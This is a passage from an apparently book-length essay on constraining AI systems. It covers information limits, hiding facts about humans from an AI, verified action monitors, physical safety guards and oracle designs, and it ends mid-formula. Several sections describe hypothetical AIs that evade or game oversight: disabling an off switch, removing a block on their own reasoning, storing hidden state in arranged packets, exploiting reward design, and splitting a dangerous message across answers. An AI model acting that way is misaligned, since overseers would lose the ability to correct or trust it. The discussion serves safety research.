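Suppose that a core asks a camera network three questions, each with 8 permitted labels, and asks a scale one question with 4 permitted values. The number of possible transcripts is at most

8 × 8 × 8 × 4 = 2¹¹ = 2,048.

The answers a deterministic core has already received determine its next question, so the questions don't add to this count. The core can end in at most 2,048 different states, whatever program it runs.

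Now suppose that a patient has a six-digit record number *S*, and that, given everything the core knows at the start, all million values are equally likely. A blind guess succeeds one time in a million. After reading its transcript *T*, the core can make a better guess, but it has only one guess *g*(*t*) for each transcript *t*. Its chance of being right is therefore

P(correct) = Σₜ P(*T* = *t* and *S* = *g*(*t*)) ≤ Σₜ P(*S* = *g*(*t*)) ≤ 2,048 × 1/1,000,000 ≈ 1/488.

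The first inequality holds because two events cannot both happen more often than one of them does. In general, *N* possible transcripts raise the chance of a correct guess at most *N*-fold. Sources that sorted the record numbers into 2,048 equal groups would nearly reach this limit, leaving the core with about 488 candidates.

The same limit has a version in terms of *mutual information*, the average number of bits by which the transcript reduces uncertainty about the secret. It cannot exceed the transcript's entropy *H*(*T*), which measures how unpredictable the transcript is:

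*I*(*S*; *T*) ≤ *H*(*T*) ≤ log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits.

A random six-digit number contains about 19.9 bits, so on average at least 8.9 bits of uncertainty remain. The limit is tighter when the answers are predictable. If each camera answer has a 99% chance of being one particular label and the other seven labels are equally likely, its entropy is about 0.11 bits instead of 3, and the whole transcript can reveal at most about 2.3 bits.

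Both limits are averages over patients, so they can hide a bad case. If the camera uses a label for only one patient, that label identifies the patient whenever it appears.

The argument also holds only if any random numbers that the core uses are independent of the secret, so that the auditor can fix them and apply the calculation to each set of values, and if the timing of answers carries no information. If the core can tell apart 16 delays for each of its four answers, the number of possible transcripts rises to 2²⁷, or about 134 million, and the limit on the chance of a correct guess exceeds 1. A missing reply also counts as an answer, so if any of the four replies can fail to arrive, there are 9 × 9 × 9 × 5 = 3,645 possible transcripts, and the limit rises to about one in 274.

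The limit is useless for the pharmacy as first described, because its sources return 46 bits per order, which allows about 70 trillion transcripts. Most of those bits are easy to cut. The exact weight can be replaced with a yes-or-no answer on whether it fits the count, and the camera's product code with a yes-or-no answer on whether it matches the order. These changes would reduce the total to 22 bits, of which 19 are the order itself. That is still slightly too many to guarantee any protection for a six-digit number, and both comparisons would move out of the readable core and into the sources.

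### Hard cases

The number of bits does not indicate what information they contain. A single bit can reveal whether a patient has HIV. Twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions can identify one record number among a million, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. Designers therefore have to restrict which questions the core may ask as well as how many.

Permitted answers may also imply a forbidden one, as when a product code reveals a diagnosis. A commenter on *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, a forum post by the researcher Steven Byrnes, describes a similar problem at a company that sold advertising data. The company removed personal details to the European legal standard, but later found that it could still narrow a customer's identity to about three people on average. An auditor who searches the transcript only for diagnoses would miss such inferences.

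A core that acts can learn things its designers never listed as questions. If no source reports whether a pharmacist is on duty, the core can call a pharmacist about a packet, then keep weighing the tray to see whether anyone comes to clear it. The counting limit still holds, because the scale's readings are answers like any others. But the list of sources no longer shows what subjects the core can ask about, since its actions can let it use a scale to measure something other than weight. The core can also store information outside its memory. If the builders wipe its memory after every order, it could arrange packets in a pattern and read the pattern later through the camera.

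A false answer gives the core a false belief rather than knowledge. If the camera network returns the 5 mg code for a 10 mg packet, the core will act as if the packet were 5 mg. Limiting what the core can know therefore doesn't limit its mistakes, and removing a source can make them worse if that source would have caught them. The auditor can at least list the possible mistakes, because 2,048 transcripts can produce at most 2,048 sets of beliefs, true or false.

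An unreliable source can also leak as much information as a reliable one. If a source always gives the wrong answer to yes-or-no questions, anyone who knows this can learn the truth by reversing its answers.

### Keeping a system ignorant of a subject

Some alignment researchers want to keep an AI ignorant of a whole subject, usually humans. Their proposals are for powerful learning systems rather than short, readable programs, so they have to control both what the system learns in training and what it can infer.

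*Epistemic exclusion* (Yudkowsky, 2015), an entry for the reference site Arbital, describes an AI that does not model some part of reality, or models it only crudely, and ideally does not want to remove the limit. One purpose would be to prevent it from manipulating its programmers. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody had investigated how to make such a limit last, and that the obvious problem is that most facts are linked to many others. An AI that predicts everything except the contents of your basement would probably build something that does the same job as a model of the basement but is not technically one. A good mathematician who must never know whether 333 is prime would have to avoid adding its digits, or multiplying 3 by 100 + 10 + 1.

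Restricting a system's access to sources cannot hide a mathematical truth from it. Under the epistemic definition, any system "knows" that 333 equals 3 × 111 before it asks its first question, because this is true in every possible situation. The system may still lack the computing power to find such a truth, and Halpern and O'Neill suggest that computational notions of knowledge may suit agents with limited resources better.

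In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant argue in detail for keeping AI systems ignorant about people. They imagine an AI that designs a city's mass transit system, which people test on data from invented cities before judging its designs. A design that looks good to the judges is more likely to be good if the AI has no model of them. With such a model, the AI may have made the design look good by learning what they approve of. Kumar and Garrabrant express this in terms of mutual information. The more information the AI's outputs share with the judges' way of judging, the less independent the audit is. They compare an AI that models its judges to a student who studies past tests instead of the material.

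Keeping the system ignorant would not solve the problem completely, because engineers who reject and debug each version until the designs look right also select for designs that fool them. Kumar and Garrabrant think this pressure is weaker because it acts only between versions, not continuously inside the system.

The other main argument is about bugs. If a programming mistake reverses the sign of an AI's objective, the result seems less dangerous when the objective is abstract, such as solving puzzles, than when it refers to what people want. An AI with a good model of human psychology could also work out which mistakes its overseers are likely to make.

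Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that such an AI might be hard to use. A transit system is for people, so even stating the task reveals something about them, and abstract puzzles reveal something about the people who designed them. When people grade an AI's reasoning as well as its results, it also learns about them from the grades. Still, the audit argument does not require the AI to be completely ignorant of its judges. Knowing less about them should make their approval somewhat better evidence.

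Evan Hubinger describes a training plan based on this idea, called STEM AI, in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). Developers would train a model only on problems in mathematics, science and engineering, and use interpretability tools to check that it reasons about nothing else. Hubinger says this check is not quite enough, because a model that reasons only about permitted problems could still create another model that reasons about everything else. He suggests either preventing the model from developing any internal search for ways to achieve a goal, or limiting any such search to the immediate task.

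Restricting a model to technical problems would greatly limit its uses, though Hubinger thinks fields such as protein folding and nanotechnology might be valuable enough to compensate. More awkwardly, the model could not help with alignment research, because its safety depends on not thinking about people or about aligning AIs with them. The model might therefore make powerful AI easier to build without making it safer.

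Byrnes's post proposes hiding only one subject from an AI, the AI itself. His "oracle" is a question-answering AI that learns to predict data from the internet and has no concept of "me". Its operators might ask for the most likely scenario in which someone discovers a cure for cancer. It would calculate the scenario and write it to disk without representing that it had done so. Byrnes argues that such a system would not manipulate its readers, because it would not know that it was a physical thing that could affect them.

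After other people commented on the post, he withdrew his claims that any fixed computation from input to output was self-unaware and that an idealised predictor plainly would be too. One commenter agreed that a self-unaware oracle would probably be safe from these problems but saw no way to build one, because a system often predicts the world better if it knows that it affects the world.

A system that reads the news can still learn about itself by acting. If newspapers report that an AI in Mexico has found a cure for cancer, the system can compare the cure with its own output. Byrnes would let the system read the news but keep any record of its own outputs out of its model of the world. Another commenter would prevent the consequences of its outputs from coming back as data, but expected this to be very hard in practice. Byrnes's approach would also need careful engineering. He notes that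 a race condition (a bug in which the result depends on which of two processes finishes first) could let facts about the physical machine into the model.

The same commenter imagined a program that knows only about computer memory and tries to fill it with zeros. It accidentally finds a security hole, then a way to make other computers send it zeros, and eventually floods the internet. The commenter admitted this would take a great deal of luck. But ignorance mainly prevents harm that requires planning, and a system with network access can do damage without knowing what a network is.

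### Whether the system can fill the gap

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, doubts that hiding information about people will work. *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* (2021) considers an AI that learns to predict what a human would say instead of answering honestly. If the AI knew little about humans, honesty might be easier to learn than prediction. But human artefacts and training an AI to answer people's questions both reveal how people think. Christiano compares the approach to "security through obscurity" because it depends on an increasingly sophisticated system failing to work out a fixed set of facts. He grants that hiding information defeats some of his own arguments for why the problem is hard, and says he might return to it if other approaches fail.

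It is also hard to measure whether the hiding has worked. A commenter on Christiano's post points out that measuring mutual information requires a secret that could have taken different values, and nobody can repeat the training in worlds where humans are different. Developers could instead train a second system to extract facts about humans from the first one's internal states. But if the second system already knows those facts, its success doesn't show that the first one knows them too.

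*For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation*, a forum post, describes how a very capable AI might deliberately remove a block on its own thinking. The AI notices that its thinking fails whenever it considers distant superintelligences. It suspects that one of them planted the block, so it removes the block to be safe. The post presents this as a single imagined scenario, and it concerns a block inside a system that can modify itself. When a source is withheld instead, the system contains no block to remove. The pharmacy core could detect that no source gives record numbers, but it still would not have the number.

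Yudkowsky replies to the problem of linked facts by arguing that most practical purposes require only partial ignorance. An AI that must not manipulate people may not need to be completely ignorant of them or perfectly accurate about everything else. This is reasonable, but he gives no way to tell how much ignorance is enough.

Hiding probably works better for some kinds of facts than for others. A random record number is unconnected to anything else, so the counting limit applies fully, and no system, however intelligent, can recover more of the number than the transcript contains. Human susceptibility to flattery, by contrast, leaves traces in almost everything people write. Designers can therefore reasonably rely on hiding passwords and record numbers from a capable system, but they should be much more reluctant to rely on hiding general facts about people.

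### The cost of knowing less

In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell proved a theorem about the value of information. One source is less informative than another if someone could produce its answers by adding noise to the other's answers or deleting detail from them. Blackwell showed that a single decision-maker's best expected payoff is never higher with the less informative source, whatever the decision, because someone with the better source can always add the noise or ignore the detail. He also proved the converse, that if one source is at least as good as another for every possible decision, the second must be a degraded version of the first.

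Suppose 90% of packets are correct, and releasing a correct packet is worth 1, releasing a wrong one is worth −20, and calling a pharmacist is worth 0.

| Source | Best policy | Expected payoff per packet |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect camera | Release when it reports a match | 0.90 |
| Same camera, with 1 answer in 10 reversed at random | Release when it reports a match | 0.81 − 20 × 0.01 = 0.61 |
| No camera | Always call a pharmacist | 0 |

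The theorem concerns the *best* use of a source. An actual core may use a source badly, for instance by following instructions that someone planted in a prescription note, and it could then do better without that source.

An overseer may also prefer a less informed core because the core's rewards don't match the overseer's goals. Suppose the builders carelessly reward the core with 1 for every packet it releases and deduct 20 whenever a pharmacist catches a wrong one. A pharmacist is on duty half the time and catches every error while there. Half of all doubtful packets are wrong. Without the duty roster, the expected payoff from releasing a doubtful packet is 1 − 20 × ½ × ½ = −4, so the core holds them all. With the roster, it releases them whenever the pharmacist is away. Its average payoff per doubtful packet rises from 0 to ½, consistent with Blackwell's theorem, but a quarter of all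 doubtful packets now reach patients with the wrong drugs.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, by Garber, Subramani and colleagues, studies a related problem, an AI that may disable its own off switch. Earlier theoretical work assumed that people know everything the AI knows, but in practice the AI may have vast amounts of private information. Limiting the AI's sources or giving the overseer the transcript can narrow that gap.

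*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) examines whether an assistant with exactly the same goals as a human might sometimes do best by obstructing what the human can observe. Blackwell's theorem does not rule this out, because it covers a single decision-maker, and with two parties, what one sees can change what the other should do.

Removing a source altogether can also leave the overseer less informed. The hospital could instead send the duty roster to the auditor but not to the core. The auditor could then check whether doubtful releases cluster in the hours when no pharmacist is on duty, which would suggest that the core was inferring the pharmacist's absence from other information.

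## Limiting what a system can do

A pharmacy robot that knows nothing about its patients can still poison one of them, so its designers also have to limit its actions. Premise 2 requires every effect a system has on the world to pass through a listed interface, where designers can add a check. The check must be correct and impossible to bypass.

### Checking every action

In computer security, a *reference monitor* is a component that checks each request before it takes effect. James Anderson described the idea in a 1972 report for the US Air Force. He wrote that the monitor must be impossible to bypass or tamper with, and small enough to analyse completely.

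A monitor can apply a rule only if it can determine what a request would do. This is hard with a general-purpose command line, where a command could do almost anything. A monitor therefore works best with a typed interface, which allows only listed actions with one clear meaning, such as "release the packet."

In *Guardians of the Agents* (2025), the computer scientist Erik Meijer describes a monitor for an AI agent that handles email. The monitor follows the agent's tool calls and stops the agent if it tries to send a summary of someone's mail outside the company. Meijer points out that such a monitor cannot enforce every rule and may act too late. In this example, the agent has already read the mail by the time the monitor blocks the message.

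### Containment verification

A monitor is a program, so it may have bugs. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) set out to prove a monitor for AI agents correct. They verify the *agent framework*, the ordinary software that carries out the actions a model chooses, rather than the model itself. Their proof represents the model as a procedure with no body that may return any action the typed interface permits, so the proof covers careless, hostile and superhuman models.

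As with verification tools, the model's answer is unconstrained, but here the answer is an action. In the pharmacy, a readable core makes the decisions, whereas Moon and Varshney let the model decide and use readable software only to permit or block its actions. Someone who reads the framework can learn which actions the agent will never take, but little about which of the permitted ones it will choose.

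The proof treats a run as a series of steps. In each step, the model issues an action *a* in state *s*, and the framework produces a *boundary event* *e* and moves to state *s*′. A boundary event represents an effect outside the framework, such as reading a file. If the framework blocks the action, the event has no effect. The policy is a condition Π(*s*, *a*, *e*, *s*′) that has to be true at every step.

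Moon and Varshney's method uses two descriptions of the framework. The abstract description contains little beyond the rules, while the concrete description follows the program's operations. A *forward simulation* links their states and has to meet three conditions:

- The two starting states correspond.
- Whenever the concrete description takes a step, the abstract one can take a step with the same action and a matching event, and the new states correspond too.
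- If the abstract step obeys the abstract policy, the concrete step obeys the concrete policy.

Under their Theorem 3.2, if the abstract description obeys its policy for every possible sequence of actions and a forward simulation exists, then the concrete description obeys its policy at every step, whatever chooses the actions. The proof takes an arbitrary concrete run and uses the simulation to build an abstract run from the same actions. The abstract run obeys its policy because all abstract runs do, and the last condition in the list then guarantees that the concrete run does too.

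So far, the theorem covers only events in a description. To apply it to real effects, Moon and Varshney assume that every external effect available to the agent passes through the typed interface and appears as a boundary event. They call this assumption *effect exclusivity*. It is almost exactly premise 2, and the theorem does not establish it. If the agent can run Python code that opens a file directly, or exploit a bug in the operating system, it can cause effects that the theorem does not cover. Moon and Varshney recommend running the framework inside a sandbox to limit the damage.

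### A policy for the pharmacy robot

Suppose the hospital lets a language model choose the robot's commands and puts a checking layer between the model and the machinery. For each order, the layer records whether the packet in the gripper has passed its checks (*m*, which starts as "no") and how many release commands it has sent (*r*, which starts at 0). The model can choose among four actions.

| Action | Condition | Effect | Change to the record |
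|---|---|---|---|
| Pick a bin | The bin number is from 1 to 1,000 | The arm puts back any packet it holds and fetches one from that bin | *m* becomes "no" |
| Check | None | The layer queries the camera network and the scale | *m* becomes "yes" if the code and weight fit the order, otherwise "no" |
| Release | *m* is "yes" and *r* is 0 | The gripper opens over the tray | *r* becomes 1 and *m* becomes "no" |
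| Call | None | A pharmacist gets an alert | None |

Under the policy, the layer commands a release only when the packet in the gripper has passed its checks, and at most once per order. Otherwise, nothing happens.

For the "at most once" part, *r* and the number of release commands both start at 0. Only the release action produces a release command, and it does so only when *r* is 0, then sets *r* to 1. No action lowers *r*. So the number of release commands always equals *r*, which never exceeds 1, whatever the model does.

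A hostile model might check a good packet, pick a different one, and then try to release the second. The layer blocks the release because picking a bin sets *m* back to "no". If the programmer had forgotten that reset, the proof of the policy would have failed in a way that pointed to the mistake.

The real program might keep a log of release commands instead of the number *r*. The abstract description can still use *r*, and the two states correspond when *r* equals the length of the log. This correspondence is a simple forward simulation, because a permitted release adds one entry to the log and raises *r* from 0 to 1, while a blocked release changes neither.

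The layer updates *r* when it sends the command, without waiting for the gripper's report. If it waited, a lost report would let the model release a second packet. The drawback is that if the gripper jams, the patient gets nothing until a pharmacist steps in.

The policy also fails to prevent extra releases if the model can start a new order. The model could have the robot release a packet, start the same order again, and release another without breaking the limit of one packet per order. The hospital's own queue therefore has to issue the orders. Moon and Varshney use the term "property-completeness gap" for this kind of mistake, in which the written policy does not capture what its designers intended, and their theorem cannot detect it.

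### The proof for PocketFlow

Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, a very small framework for building agents, and believe theirs is the first proof of this kind for an agent framework. They wrote the program in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. Dafny translates the verified program into Python. Under the policy, the agent may read files only inside one folder, call only approved tools, and take only a limited number of steps.

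Language models wrote most of the specification and proof. A model that can see a program may write a specification that only restates it, so the model that derived the safety property did not see the code. Each result then had to pass three tests. The text had to be valid Dafny, and two altered versions had to fail, one with the substance of the proof removed and one with a planted error.

They ran the process four times, on one agent that reads files and another that retrieves documents. Every part passed, and Dafny took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds to check each path through an agent. Each run used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

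One specification for the document agent passed all three tests without restricting which documents the agent could open. The agent may open only approved documents, but the template for the safety property had places only for file paths and tool calls. When the model could see the code, it identified this mismatch and left the list of tool calls empty. "Every tool call is approved" was then true because the specification contained no tool calls, and no rule covered the documents. When the model could not see the code, it used the tool list to stand for the documents, so the rule did restrict something. That version also passed all three tests. Moon and Varshney recommend a further test that each rule applies to something that can happen. A person has to read the policy until that test is in place, and probably afterwards too.

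The guarantee also does not cover anything that depends on what the agent's words mean, including truthfulness, deception and manipulation. It does not limit harm done with permitted actions either. For instance, the tool rule governs which tools the agent calls, so it does not by itself stop the agent from using an approved email tool to send a file to a stranger. Moon and Varshney argue that their guarantee does not weaken as models become more capable. This is true of the rules themselves, but a more capable model may find more harmful uses for what they allow.

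### Whether the proof also keeps attackers out

An attacker might try to take over the checking layer, for example by sending it data that it mistakenly runs as code. PocketFlow's policy has no rule against such *code injection*, and Chlipala argues in *Subversion Resistance for Free from Formal Verification* that the policy does not need one.

A proof that a program meets its specification rules out attacks that run arbitrary code, provided the specification forbids at least one behaviour that the programming language can express. An attacker who could run any code could produce the forbidden behaviour, but the proof establishes that the program never behaves that way. Chlipala gives the example of an online service that adds positive numbers. A proof that its output is always positive is enough, because an attacker who could install arbitrary code could make the service return zero.

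This argument works and spares engineers from listing every possible attack, but it excludes only attackers who gain complete freedom. If one part of the service computes the sum and a later part replaces anything that isn't positive with 1, an attacker who takes over the first part can make every answer 7 without violating the specification. A stricter specification that requires the output to be the correct sum would rule this out.

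A checking layer around an AI model is built this way. Someone who plants instructions in a prescription note may control the language model completely, but the release rule will still hold because its proof allowed for any action by the model. The rule therefore protects the patient from some of the things the attacker could do, but it is not evidence that the model is free of the attacker's influence. Similarly, Chlipala's reassurance covers learned components only when they are neatly separated implementation details, and he acknowledges that much current AI development makes them central to meeting the specification.

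The proof must also cover the software that the attacker targets. Moon and Varshney exclude bugs in the Python runtime, so their proof would not rule out code injection through such a bug.

### Plans that a checker approves in advance

Meijer wants agents to write out a whole plan and prove that it is safe before carrying out any of it. The plan uses names for results that do not exist yet. For example, a plan for summarising a user's mail might be to fetch the emails and call them *E*, summarise *E* and call the summary *S*, and then show *S* to the user. The model writes the plan before the agent opens any mail, so instructions hidden in an email cannot add a step.

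A malicious user or a misleading tool description could still lead the model to write a bad plan, such as one that also sends *S* to an outside address. A checker can trace where data from the mailbox may go and reject that plan before the agent reads anything.

For other plans, the checker needs a precise statement of the goal. Meijer imagines a user who asks an agent to delete foo.txt and bar.txt. The agent plans to run a single command that deletes every text file. If the requirement is only that those two files are gone, the plan satisfies it. For the checker to reject the plan, the requirement must also state that every other file remains.

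Meijer proposes that the agent itself supply the proof, although in his examples existing analysis tools do the checking. He expects planning to improve an agent's reasoning but acknowledges that nobody has formally measured how it affects the quality of agents' answers to users. How much planning in advance limits an agent probably depends on the task. An agent can plan a summary in advance, but if the user asks it to do whatever the next email requests, the right steps depend on text it has not yet read.

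Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) mathematically formalize the relation between an AI that proposes and a checker that approves in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*. Their "AIOracle" is any system that learns from data and then responds to prompts, including chatbots, classifiers and agents. They define a condition φ that is true when a response is correct, useful and harmless, though they accept that no program can compute it.

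A system is *p*-complete if, with no attacker present, its responses satisfy φ with probability at least *p*. The definition of security adds an attacker who chooses the prompts. Depending on the setting, the attacker may also see the model, tamper with its training data, or add text to its context. The attacker's *advantage* is the amount by which the probability of a bad response exceeds 1 − *p*. The system is secure to within ε if no efficient attacker has an advantage above ε, excluding trivial attacks such as teaching the model a falsehood and then asking about it.

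In their main construction, a "creative" AI proposes a response and a "boring" AI accepts or rejects it. If the boring AI is *p*₁-complete at its task and the creative AI is *p*₂-complete at its own, the pair is complete with probability at least

*p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1.

Two systems that each succeed 99% of the time therefore both succeed at least 98% of the time. With an attacker present, the probability of a bad response is at most (1 − *p*₁) + (1 − *p*₂) + ε₁ + ε₂. If the advantages ε₁ and ε₂ are also limited to 1% each, this upper bound is 4%.

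The theorem takes the checker's reliability as given, but achieving that reliability is the hard part. Villa and colleagues note that the checker may have to be about as complex as the AI it checks. If it is another neural network, its 99% reliability was measured on particular inputs, and an attacker will look for different ones.

They would therefore like the boring AI to prove that the proposed code meets a written list of requirements. This works only if the creative AI cooperates by writing code with enough structure and documentation to make a proof possible. No checker can correctly decide for every program whether that program will ever do something forbidden. A checker that never approves a harmful program must sometimes reject a safe one, and it will reject many safe programs if their code is tangled.

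If the checker is sound and nothing runs without its approval, an AI that refuses to cooperate makes the system useless rather than dangerous. The pharmacy's checking layer needs no cooperation from the AI because it checks one simple action at a time. A checker does need it when an AI submits a whole program in a general-purpose language.

Villa and colleagues also find a conflict between keeping training data secret and making a model useful. Suppose an attacker who sees a classifier has an advantage of at most ε in telling which of two versions of a training example it learned from. If the classifier learned from *n* labelled pictures of cats and dogs, and its algorithm doesn't depend on the names of the two labels, it can tell cats from dogs with probability at most ½ + *n*ε. For 1,000 pictures and an ε of 0.0001, the limit is 60%. With an ε of 0.001, the limit exceeds 100% and so has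 no effect, which means the conflict is serious only when the secrecy requirement is very strict. Villa and colleagues suggest keeping private data out of the training set instead.

### Guards for physical machines

Blocking a robot arm's next command may not prevent a collision, because the arm has momentum. The *Simplex architecture*, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s, deals with this by pairing a complex, unverified controller with a simple, verified one. A small decision module lets the complex controller run as long as the simple one could still bring the machine to safety, and switches to the simple one just before that becomes impossible.

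Suppose the pharmacy arm moves towards a wall at 0.5 metres per second, can speed up or brake at 2 metres per second squared, and has a guard that checks it 100 times a second. In the worst case, the complex controller accelerates until the next check. The arm then travels about 0.5 cm and reaches 0.52 metres per second, and braking takes another

0.52² / (2 × 2) = 0.0676 metres, or about 6.8 cm.

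The guard therefore has to take over when the wall is about 7.3 cm away. This calculation depends only on the arm's limits and on correct measurements of its speed and position, not on how the complex controller works. Conventional sensors in the joints can supply those measurements, and the wall does not move. But if a pharmacist reaches into the robot's path, the guard needs the hand's position, and the robot may rely on a neural network for that.

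Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, distinguish a machine's model of where things are from its model of how things move. Engineers can often write down the rules of motion and verify a guard that applies them. But if the guard and the controller rely on the same neural network to locate objects, the guard will miss any pedestrian the controller misses.

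In 2018, an Uber self-driving car in Arizona killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across the road. The car's sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. Its software kept changing her classification between vehicle, bicycle, something else and unknown, so the car never established her path. Even a perfectly verified guard would have had no better information if it relied on the same data.

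Bloomfield and Rushby compare eight designs, which differ mainly in where the guard's picture comes from.

| Guard on the AI's actions | Source of the guard's picture | Can engineers assure the whole system? |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | No |
| Conventional backup | Conventional sensing | Yes |
| Verified action guard | The AI's own perception | No |
| Action guard and conventional backup | The AI's perception for the guard, conventional sensing for the backup | Yes |
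| Action guard | A separate AI perception system | No |
| Action guard | One picture built by two different AI perception systems | Weakly |
| Action guard and conventional backup | The two-system picture for the guard, conventional sensing for the backup | Yes |
| Action guard and several backups, each for one kind of situation | The same, with an assured detector that chooses the backup | Yes |

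Every design rated "yes" has a backup that does not depend on unassured AI perception, so the table largely supports the objection. A second AI perception system is rated "weakly" at best because, as Bloomfield and Rushby point out, some scenes are hard for any system to interpret, so both may fail together.

Conventional backups are crude. A car that brakes whenever its radar finds an obstacle will brake for cardboard boxes, and braking does not prevent every kind of crash. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore propose a middle layer that uses AI to avoid trouble earlier. They compare it with the limitation system in a nuclear power plant, which is designed to keep the reactor within a safe range so that the emergency shutdown system rarely has to act. The middle layer doesn't need strong assurance, because it only has to make emergency stops rare enough to tolerate. Backups specialised for different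 conditions could also help. For example, a car could rely on radar and emergency braking in heavy traffic, and on a motorway control its speed without AI, using cameras that cover more of the road ahead.

They also suggest changing the task. A driverless shuttle bus on its own fenced track, for example, does not have to recognise pedestrians. This seems the most promising reply for the pharmacy. A force limiter can stop the gripper from crushing tablets without identifying them, but no conventional sensor can identify which of two white tablets is the right one. If the hospital bought packets with barcodes, an ordinary barcode reader could compare each packet with the order. The guard would then depend on the supplier to label each packet correctly, but no longer on the camera network.

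### Answers as actions

The pharmacy policy lets the language model call a pharmacist at any time. If the model also controls the wording of the message, it could write that the camera is broken and that the pharmacist should put the packet in the tray by hand. The checking layer does not check what the pharmacist does by hand, so effect exclusivity fails even though the software works correctly. The hospital could prevent this by allowing only a few fixed messages, such as "codes differ" and "weight out of range".

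Alignment researchers have studied how to limit question-answering AIs, whose answers may be their only effect on the world. Sarma and Hay (2017), in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, list several proposed controls, including restricting the AI to yes-or-no answers and resetting it after each question so that it cannot manipulate someone over a long conversation.

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) offer two designs meant to be safe even under deliberately pessimistic assumptions. They assume that the AI seeks as much reward as possible, and that at least one answer it could give would persuade or trick people into releasing it, which would bring it the maximum reward.

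Their *counterfactual* design rewards the AI only for answers that nobody reads. After the AI answers, a random process occasionally hides the answer from everyone. When this happens, an automatic system waits for the true value *F* and scores the answer *o*, for example with −(*F* − *o*)². Otherwise, the operators shut the AI down with a reward of zero before reading the answer. A manipulative answer gains the AI nothing, because its reward is already fixed by the time anyone reads the answer. The AI does best by giving the expected value of *F* in a world where nobody sees its answer.

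They tested this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 invented companies. Each company earned a fixed amount if the prediction stayed hidden, or 70% of that amount plus 60% of the prediction if people saw it. The network's error fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on published ones. For a company that would earn 6 without a published prediction, the network learns to predict 6, and publishing that prediction raises the profit to 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. A prediction of 10.5 would have come true, since 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5, but an AI rewarded for published predictions would be choosing the company's profit as much as forecasting it.

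The counterfactual design loses accuracy whenever people's reactions to an answer change the outcome. It also works only for questions whose answers an automatic system can later score. To ask whether a medical treatment works, the operators must test the treatment when the answer is hidden. They also must not ask a second AI the same question after hiding the first one's answer, because the first might anticipate this and predict what would happen once people read the second answer.

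In the *low-bandwidth* design, people read every answer, but the AI has to choose from a short list of answers that its operators believe to be safe. For example, it might pick the company on a list that is likely to perform best on the stock market next week, and receive a reward based on how that company ranks. The AI must maximize only its reward for the current question. Otherwise, it could spread a dangerous message across many answers that are each harmless on their own.

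Two AIs could do the same together. Suppose the operators consider any 5-bit message safe but need one of 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits. They might ask each AI for half of the answer. If they can't verify the first half before seeing the second, the two AIs could each supply half of a dangerous message. Checking and rewarding each half separately avoids this, but many questions can't be split into halves that can be checked separately.

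The low-bandwidth design therefore gives up detail, and it doesn't prevent self-fulfilling answers. If investors buy whichever stock the AI names, the AI can make an unlikely winner likely to win by naming it. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not people hear it. Both designs also depend on the AI pursuing the reward as its designers defined it, for one question at a time. The formal models assume the AI does this, but neither design ensures that a trained network will.

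Even an honest answer with no hidden purpose can do harm if the wrong person uses it. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, model an AI that gives public advice to a defender and an attacker whose interests are exactly opposed. Both have limited computing power, and the attacker is at least as capable as the defender. For a broad class of games, they prove that advice that always lets the defender find her best strategy also lets the attacker find his, because he can work it out from hers by solving a set of linear equations. The AI can avoid this only by being less helpful or by distinguishing the attacker from the defender.

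Mattsson and colleagues also give a simpler example, which concerns information. Treasure lies in one of two places, and a defender and an attacker each choose one place to search. If only one of them chooses correctly, that person gets all of it. Otherwise they split it equally, even if both chose the wrong place. Without advice, each expects half. If an AI tells only the defender where the treasure is, she expects three quarters, but if it tells both, each still expects half. Mattsson and colleagues also construct a game in which revealing part of the truth helps the defender without helping the attacker, while revealing all of it does not. So an AI that can withhold some details may sometimes protect people better than one that must answer fully or stay silent.

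## What a narrow interface makes transparent

Premise 3, that people can read the core, is true of the pharmacy robot. But the robot's rule compares product codes, and if those codes don't stand for the products people think they do, the rule doesn't explain why the robot released a packet.

### What an auditor can reconstruct

For the order of 24 half-gram tablets, where the core accepts weights from 11,800 to 12,200 milligrams, the transcript might contain these four exchanges.

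| Source | Answer | What the core did next |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Product 417, count 24, no pharmacist needed | Sent the gripper to the bin for product 417 |
| Gripper | Closed | Queried the camera network |
| Camera network | Product 417 | Queried the scale |
| Scale | 12,050 milligrams | Released the packet |

An auditor can replay these steps, then change an answer and see what the core does instead. If the camera network had returned any of the other 999 codes, the core would have called a pharmacist. The camera network and the scale can return 65,536,000 combinations of answers, and only 401 lead to a release, all of them with product 417 and an acceptable weight. This completely explains the core's part in the release.

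An auditor who changes one answer at a time can miss a cause. If the camera network returns 418 and the scale returns 9,000 milligrams, the core calls a pharmacist. Making only one answer acceptable would not prevent the call, so the auditor has to change both to get a release.

The effects of changing an early answer are harder to work out. If the language model had returned product 418, the core would have sent the gripper to a different bin, and the camera network and the scale would have examined a different packet. The robot never picked up that packet, so the transcript contains no answers about it. The auditor can work out what the core would have done after each possible answer, but not which answers it would have received.

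The transcript also doesn't show whether the packet held product 417, so somebody has to look at the packet to find out. As with the 10 mg tablets, it doesn't show why the camera network returned the code either.

### Networks that name what they see

Machine learning researchers have studied a similar arrangement in *concept bottleneck models*. A network looks at an image and outputs a list of concepts that people have named, such as "bone spur". A simpler predictor then sees only the concepts and gives the final answer. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write the whole model as

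*ŷ* = *f*(*g*(*x*)),

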